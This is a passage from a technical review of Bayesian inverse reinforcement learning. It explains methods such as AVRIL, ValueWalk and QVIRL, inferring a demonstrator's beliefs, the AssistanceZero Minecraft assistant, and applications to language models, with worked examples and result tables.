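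The five numbers also predicted cognitive impairment to some extent. In cross-validation, a classifier that used them ranked a person with cognitive impairment above one without it 70% of the time, compared with 62% for the test's usual total score. On 68 people set aside for a final test, the figures were 67% and 63%. Adding the five numbers to the total score raised the 63% to 71%.

### Simulated and real recovery

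The table compares what each method needs to know with what it estimates.

| Method | Given in advance | Estimated | How researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felso | payments, fee and map | five planning costs and β | simulated people; waits imposed on real people |
| Schultheis and colleagues | mechanics and noise | effort and outcome penalties | simulated movements; likeness to a monkey's reaches |
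| Straub and colleagues (reaching) | target, mechanics, form of the noise | two costs and two noise levels | simulated movements |
| Niehues and colleagues | stimuli, form of beliefs and noise | beliefs, noise and costs | comparison of cost functions on five datasets |
| Mehrdad and colleagues | posture, target, duration and mechanics | changing weights on seven costs | error in predicted joint angles |
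| Inverse rational inattention | true states and choice frequencies | a set of utilities and information costs | two conditions that the choices must satisfy |
| Kang and colleagues | reward for the shopping task | β and four features of speech | artificial data; prediction of cognitive status |

A simulation can show whether the data contain enough information to recover the costs when the model is right, but not whether the model is right about people. In Felso's results, the depth cost was fairly easy to recover from simulated people, but with real people the method could do little more than separate high imposed costs from low ones.

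Among the planning and movement studies in the table, only Felso's changed a cost for real people and tested whether the estimated cost changed with it. A reaching experiment could do the same with a robot handle that resists the arm by a known amount. If the estimated effort penalty rose with the resistance while the estimates of noise and belief stayed the same, this would be better evidence that the penalty measures effort than a close fit to the data.

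## Reward inference for larger problems, 2021 to 2026

For years, Bayesian IRL worked only on small problems, because samplers such as PolicyWalk have to solve planning problems repeatedly. Solving one takes moments in a grid of nine cells, but *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) points out that solving one in a video game means training a neural network, which can easily take hours.

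### From Q-values back to rewards

The calculation is much easier in the opposite direction. If the learner starts from a set of Q-values, it can find the rewards in one step:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (average of the highest Q-value in the next state).

The walker on the hill has only four Q-values, because there are two states (bottom and top) and two actions (stay and move). The table shows the rewards calculated from them at γ = 0.9.

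| Action | Q-value | Highest Q-value in the next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the bottom | 5.4 | 6 | 5.4 − 5.4 = 0 |
| Climb | 6 | 10 | 6 − 9 = −3 |
| Stay at the top | 10 | 10 | 10 − 9 = 1 |
| Descend | 5.4 | 6 | 5.4 − 5.4 = 0 |

These are the rewards of the walker who likes the view and finds the climb tiring. Getting from the rewards to the Q-values takes longer, because the value of staying at the top depends on itself. A common method, value iteration, starts from zero and applies the equation repeatedly. Its first three estimates for staying at the top are 1, 1.9 and 2.71, and after 20 rounds the estimate is still only 8.8, compared with a final value of 10.

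Each Q-value can affect several rewards. If we raise the Q-value of climbing from 6 to 7, the reward for climbing rises to −2, but the rewards for staying at the bottom and for descending both fall to −0.9. A learner that works with Q-values therefore has to compare the whole set of implied rewards with its prior.

### A single Q-function

Chan and van der Schaar wanted a method for settings such as medicine, where a learner has only records of what doctors did and cannot try out treatments on patients. Their method, AVRIL, uses variational inference. Instead of drawing samples from the posterior, it takes a simple family of distributions and looks for the member closest to the posterior. One neural network gives a mean and a variance for the reward in each state, and another gives the Q-values. AVRIL trains both at once to maximise the sum of three terms:

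- the log-probability of the demonstrator's actions under the Boltzmann rule, given the Q-values;
- minus the KL divergence of the reward distribution from the prior;
- a weight w times the log-density that the reward distribution gives to the rewards implied by the Q-values.

The first term alone would train the learner to copy the demonstrator. The third term connects the two networks, so the learner never solves a separate planning problem. Chan and van der Schaar report that, on medical data and simulated control tasks, the learner performs competitively with methods designed only for imitation.

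However, AVRIL learns only one set of Q-values, which corresponds to one reward function. Its reward distribution therefore has to stay close to that function, even if very different reward functions explain the behaviour equally well.

The width of the distribution can then be found with a short calculation, which is not in the paper. If the prior for a reward is Gaussian with standard deviation σ₀, and the implied reward equals the prior mean, the sum of the three terms is highest when the variance is (1 − w) × σ₀². At w = 0.1 the distribution is almost as wide as the prior, and at w = 1 or more it shrinks to a point. Observing the same action again adds the same terms again, so the width does not change. AVRIL's uncertainty about this reward therefore depends on w, which the designer chose, and not on the amount of data.

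Bajgar and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026 when they ran a version of AVRIL on a grid of nine cells. At w = 0.1, the distribution was almost the same as the prior. At w = 0.2, the standard deviation was below 0.2 in five cells where it should have been between 40 and 64. At w = 0.5, it was almost zero in eight of the nine cells.

### Sampling Q-values

In 2024, Bajgar and colleagues returned to sampling with ValueWalk, which moves through the space of Q-values instead of rewards. At each step it proposes new Q-values, converts them into rewards, and calculates how probable the rewards are under the prior and how probable the behaviour is given the Q-values. Because these calculations are smooth, ValueWalk can also use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler that uses the slope of the posterior to find distant points that are still probable.

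The conversion stretches some parts of the space more than others, so the prior needs a correction, the determinant of I − γP, where P contains the probabilities of going from one state and action to the next under the optimal policy. For the walker, the determinant is 0.1 if the best policy is to climb and stay at the top, and 0.01 if it is to stay put in both places. A sampler without the correction would make reward functions that favour staying put ten times too probable relative to those that favour climbing. Bajgar and colleagues report that leaving out the correction made no significant difference to their samples.

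They compared ValueWalk with PolicyWalk and with a version of PolicyWalk that also uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The table gives the number of seconds each method took to produce the equivalent of one independent sample.

| Method | 9 cells | 36 cells | 144 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with the newer sampler | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

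On the largest grid, the newer sampler gave a 13-fold gain, and switching to Q-values gave a further 24-fold gain. On the smallest grid, the posteriors from PolicyWalk and ValueWalk did not differ significantly, as expected if both sample correctly.

That posterior also shows an ambiguity like the one in the example of the office worker, who might only want to get away from the desk. The true reward in the final cell was 10, but the demonstrations were also consistent with a slightly negative reward there, provided the other cells had negative rewards too. AVRIL's distribution was so narrow that it gave almost no probability to the true value.

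ValueWalk can also handle continuous states. In three standard control tasks (balancing a pole, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a spacecraft), it came close to the demonstrator's performance with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL needed. But it took 2 to 19 hours to train, while AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes.

### A distribution over Q-values

Q-based Variational IRL, or QVIRL, combines the speed of variational inference with uncertainty about the Q-values. Bajgar and colleagues published it in August 2026. It works as follows:

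1. **Estimate each Q-value.** For any state and action, a neural network gives a mean and a standard deviation for the Q-value, along with a short list of numbers called an embedding.
2. **Estimate how the Q-values vary together.** The more similar two embeddings are, the more strongly QVIRL correlates their Q-values.
3. **Derive the rewards.** QVIRL applies the one-step formula to the whole distribution, which gives a mean and a variance for each reward.
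4. **Score the behaviour.** It calculates how probable the demonstrator's actions are, averaged over the uncertain Q-values.
5. **Adjust the network.** It changes the network to make the actions more probable and to keep the reward distribution close to the prior, then repeats the process.

The correlations in step 2 matter because choices depend only on the differences between Q-values. Lowering both Q-values at the top of the hill by 10 gives the rewards of the walker who likes the climb, without changing any choices. To represent uncertainty about which walker made the choices, a learner therefore needs to raise or lower the two Q-values together.

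Step 3 requires the highest of several uncertain Q-values, which does not follow a Gaussian distribution even if each Q-value does. QVIRL uses a 1961 approximation by Charles Clark, which replaces the maximum of two Gaussians with a single Gaussian of the same mean and variance, then repeats this with each remaining action. For two independent Q-values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the maximum has a mean of 0.56. A simpler approximation, which considers only the action with the highest mean, would give 0 and so overestimate the reward for the action that led to this state.

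In step 4, uncertainty makes the predicted choices less extreme. For two actions whose Q-values differ by μ on average, with variance v, the approximate probability of choosing the better one is

1 / (1 + exp(−βμ / √(1 + 3β²v/π²))).

If β = 1 and μ = 2, this is 88% when the learner is certain of the difference and 79% when v = 4.

In large problems, step 5 needs an extra setting for how much weight the prior gets. Bayes' rule determines this weight in a small grid, but the designer has to choose it in a continuous space, where QVIRL compares rewards with the prior only at a sample of states.

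### Calibration and caution

Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL on 100 random grids of 64 cells. The learner saw five demonstrations of up to five steps each, so most cells did not appear in any of them. They used ValueWalk's samples as the reference for the true posterior. Returns in the table are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy for the true reward scores 100. The cautious policies maximise the average return over the worst 10% of reward functions (the CVaR described in the section on acting). The last two rows show how the policies perform on the worst 10% of reward functions under ValueWalk's posterior.

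| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 89% | 90% | 52% |
| Return, policy for the mean reward | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |
| Return, cautious policy | 75.8 | 66.9 | 36.7 |
| Worst 10%, policy for the mean reward | 59.9 | 49.0 | −86.3 |
| Worst 10%, cautious policy | 62.1 | 49.7 | 14.0 |

QVIRL's intervals were about as reliable as ValueWalk's. AVRIL's were much too narrow, even though Bajgar and colleagues had tuned it on separate grids to match ValueWalk's posterior. The benefit of caution is less clear. QVIRL's cautious policy improved the worst 10% by only 0.7, well within the margin of error, and reduced the average return under the posterior from 106 to 90. Bajgar and colleagues think QVIRL represents the extremes of the posterior less accurately than its mean.

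A smaller example shows how caution can change a decision. The learner was given the reward of every cell in a grid except one. Its prior for that cell's reward had a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. The single demonstration went around the cell, and an apprentice starting from another corner could either cut through it or go around. Under the mean reward, cutting through was worth 8.0 and going around 5.2. When the learner subtracted two standard deviations from the uncertain reward, cutting through was worth 2.7, so the apprentice went around.

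### Landing, driving and two Atari games

In the larger tests, the learner's posterior could not be compared with a reference, so the results mainly concern performance. In Lunar Lander, the state is eight numbers describing a spacecraft's position and motion. In the highway task, a car must drive quickly through traffic without colliding. QVIRL matched the demonstrator with fewer demonstrations than the other methods, and its results varied less between runs. The advantage disappeared with more data, and all the methods reached the demonstrator's level after 15 demonstrations in Lunar Lander and three on the highway.

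QVIRL also learned Pong and Space Invaders from screen pixels, which Bajgar and colleagues describe as a first for Bayesian IRL. They compared it with behaviour cloning, which copies the demonstrator's actions directly, and IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that learns a single set of Q-values. Each method had 20 demonstrations.

| Method | Pong score | Space Invaders score |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 19.1 | 597 |
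| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | 740 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | 658 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | 701 |

QVIRL's scores were within the margin of error of IQ-Learn's. QVIRL gave much higher probability than the other methods to the actions in demonstrations it had not seen. Part of this advantage may come from the softer predictions of step 4, because a method that is never very confident is penalised less when it is wrong.

A learner can also use its uncertainty to choose which demonstrations to request. In the grids, the learner could pick the starting points of up to 30 further demonstrations, aiming to learn as much about the reward as possible. QVIRL did nearly as well as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten requests. In Lunar Lander, where ValueWalk would have been too slow, QVIRL's choices worked much better than random ones.

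All the demonstrators in these tests were computer programs that followed the Boltzmann rule, and the learner used the β that had generated their behaviour. In a separate test in grid worlds, Bajgar and colleagues gave QVIRL the wrong β. As in the experiments by Ghosal and colleagues, underestimating β slightly was safer than overestimating it, and with a single demonstration QVIRL did best when β was set too low. Bajgar and colleagues left inferring β along with the Q-values to future work.

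### A place for effort

QVIRL has no separate term for effort, but its rewards can depend on the action, so they can include a cost of effort. In Lunar Lander, for example, the true reward penalises firing the engines. The experiment measured how well the apprentice landed, but did not test whether QVIRL had recovered this penalty.

One way to add effort would be through the prior. Suppose the learner knows the effort e(a) that each action takes, and assumes that

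R(s, a) = g(s) − λe(a),

where g(s) is the reward for being in a state and λ is the effort price. If the priors for g and λ are independent Gaussians, the prior for R is Gaussian too, which is the form that QVIRL uses. Its mean is lower for tiring actions by the expected λ times e(a). The uncertainty about λ, with variance v, adds v × e(a) × e(a′) to the covariance between the rewards of two actions. If the walker turned out to find one hill more tiring than expected, the learner would then expect the same of every other hill. A Gaussian would give some probability to a negative λ, so a learner that wanted to rule out a liking for effort would need a different prior.

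This would not remove the ambiguity between the two walkers. QVIRL would rate the walker who finds climbing tiring as more probable, but only because the prior does.

### Inferring what the demonstrator believes

The one-step formula also depends on where each action leads. If the walker wrongly believes that the path is blocked, a learner that assumes the walker knows it is open will misread the decision to stay at the bottom. Reddy and colleagues inferred such beliefs from tasks with known rewards. Wei, Zeng and colleagues inferred the beliefs and the reward at the same time in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

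Behaviour alone cannot separate reward from beliefs, since a person may pursue something because it is very valuable or because they are too optimistic about reaching it. Wei and colleagues therefore use a prior that favours accurate beliefs. It takes the log-probability of the recorded outcomes under the demonstrator's beliefs and multiplies it by a weight that represents how well informed the demonstrator is. Although the model is Bayesian, their algorithms find only the most probable combination of reward and beliefs and do not estimate uncertainty.

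In a grid of 25 cells, the demonstrator travelled to the top right corner. When the prior weight was very low (0.001), the learner inferred that the demonstrator believed it could take impossible diagonal short cuts towards the goal, and it spread the reward over distant cells. At weights of 0.5 and 10, the learner inferred fewer impossible moves and placed the reward close to the corner.

A high weight also makes the learner cautious. The learner tries to make the demonstrator's recorded behaviour look better than anything its own policy could achieve in the inferred environment. The prior keeps that environment realistic only where there is data. Elsewhere the environment can be made arbitrarily unfavourable, so the learner plans for bad outcomes in unfamiliar situations. In nine tests with simulated walking and running robots, at least one of the method's two versions generally matched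 or beat older methods, though the version that solves the full problem was less stable in training.

This robustness comes from assuming that the demonstrator understands the environment well, so these tests do not show that the method can correct for people's mistaken beliefs. Wei and colleagues leave the choice of a prior for biased people to future work.

### Helping to build a house

In all these methods, the learner finishes learning before it acts. In an assistance game, it has to act while still uncertain about the goal. Until recently, researchers had solved such games only with about 20 or fewer possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, increased the number to more than 10^400.

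Their game takes place in a version of the block-building video game Minecraft. A person and an assistant share a space of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each empty or holding one of nine kinds of block. The person has a particular house in mind, and the assistant sees only what the person does. Whenever either player places or removes a block, the reward is 1 if the change is correct and −1 if it is incorrect.

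Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Their own method, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A neural network predicts what the person will do next and how much reward each action will bring. A search procedure then chooses the assistant's actions by using these predictions to compare possible sequences of moves.

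They tested the assistants with a simulated person on 1,000 games with houses that had not appeared in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | none |
| PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

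The trained assistant did just as well without the search, so the search was needed mainly for training.

In a study with real players, the AssistanceZero assistant significantly reduced the number of actions they took to build their houses. The players rated it considerably more helpful than an assistant trained to imitate recorded play, and nearly as helpful as an expert human. It also learned from corrections. In one case, it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

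The network replaces the posterior of Bayesian IRL, because it learns to make predictions that account for the uncertainty without listing the possible goals. The assistant also depends on a good model of people. The best one Laidlaw and colleagues found combined imitation of human players with search.

The assistant saves people effort, but its reward does not account for effort. A correct block earns the same reward whether the person or the assistant places it, and walking has no penalty. The assistant would therefore have no direct incentive to take over the most tiring work and leave the person the part they enjoy.

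### Language models as demonstrators

Researchers have also applied Bayesian IRL to language models by treating the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or part of a word) as the action. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) adapted AVRIL to this setting.

In *X-KD* (Cai and Yuan, 2026), the demonstrator is a large language model and the learner is a smaller one. Companies often train small models to imitate large ones because small models are cheaper to run. Cai and Yuan add AVRIL's other two terms to this training, so the small model must also fit an inferred reward function. With a 77-million-parameter learner, their best version scored higher than the best older method on summarising news articles (13.81 against 13.69) and on translation (26.73 against 26.65), but solved slightly fewer school mathematics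 problems (12.35% against 12.50%).

These gains are small, and the models are tiny by current standards. The results also depend on the weight w, as with the original AVRIL. Cai and Yuan judge the inferred reward only by whether it helps training, so the experiments do not show that it resembles what the large model learned to pursue. Their method does not model a cost of effort.

*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) focuses more on the reward itself. It infers a posterior over reward weights from the answers that an "expert" model and a baseline model give to the same prompts. An audit then has three stages: measure how many reward functions remain plausible, check whether the posterior's uncertainty can be trusted, and test whether the inferred reward is useful for training.

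*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "effort" with a different meaning. The study fits a psychological model of polite speech to language models' choices. In a typical question, someone has baked a cake that deserves one star, and the language model must choose from eight descriptions, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The psychological model assumes that speakers follow the Boltzmann rule and weigh three goals: being informative, being kind, and appearing to strike a certain balance between the two. Murthy and colleagues start with a uniform prior over the weights on these goals and infer a posterior from the choices.

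Here, effort is how much reasoning the language model may do before it answers. The researchers set it to none, low or medium as a condition of the experiment, and the speaker's utility does not include a cost for it. On a scale from 0 (kind) to 1 (informative), the estimated balance that the speaker aims to convey was 0.23 higher with low effort and 0.21 higher with medium effort than with none.

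The comparison with no reasoning is hard to interpret because, for Google and OpenAI, it also involved a different model. The low and medium settings used the same model, and the difference between them was not significant. To infer whether a language model avoids effort, a learner would need to vary the reward for a good answer and let the model choose how long to think.
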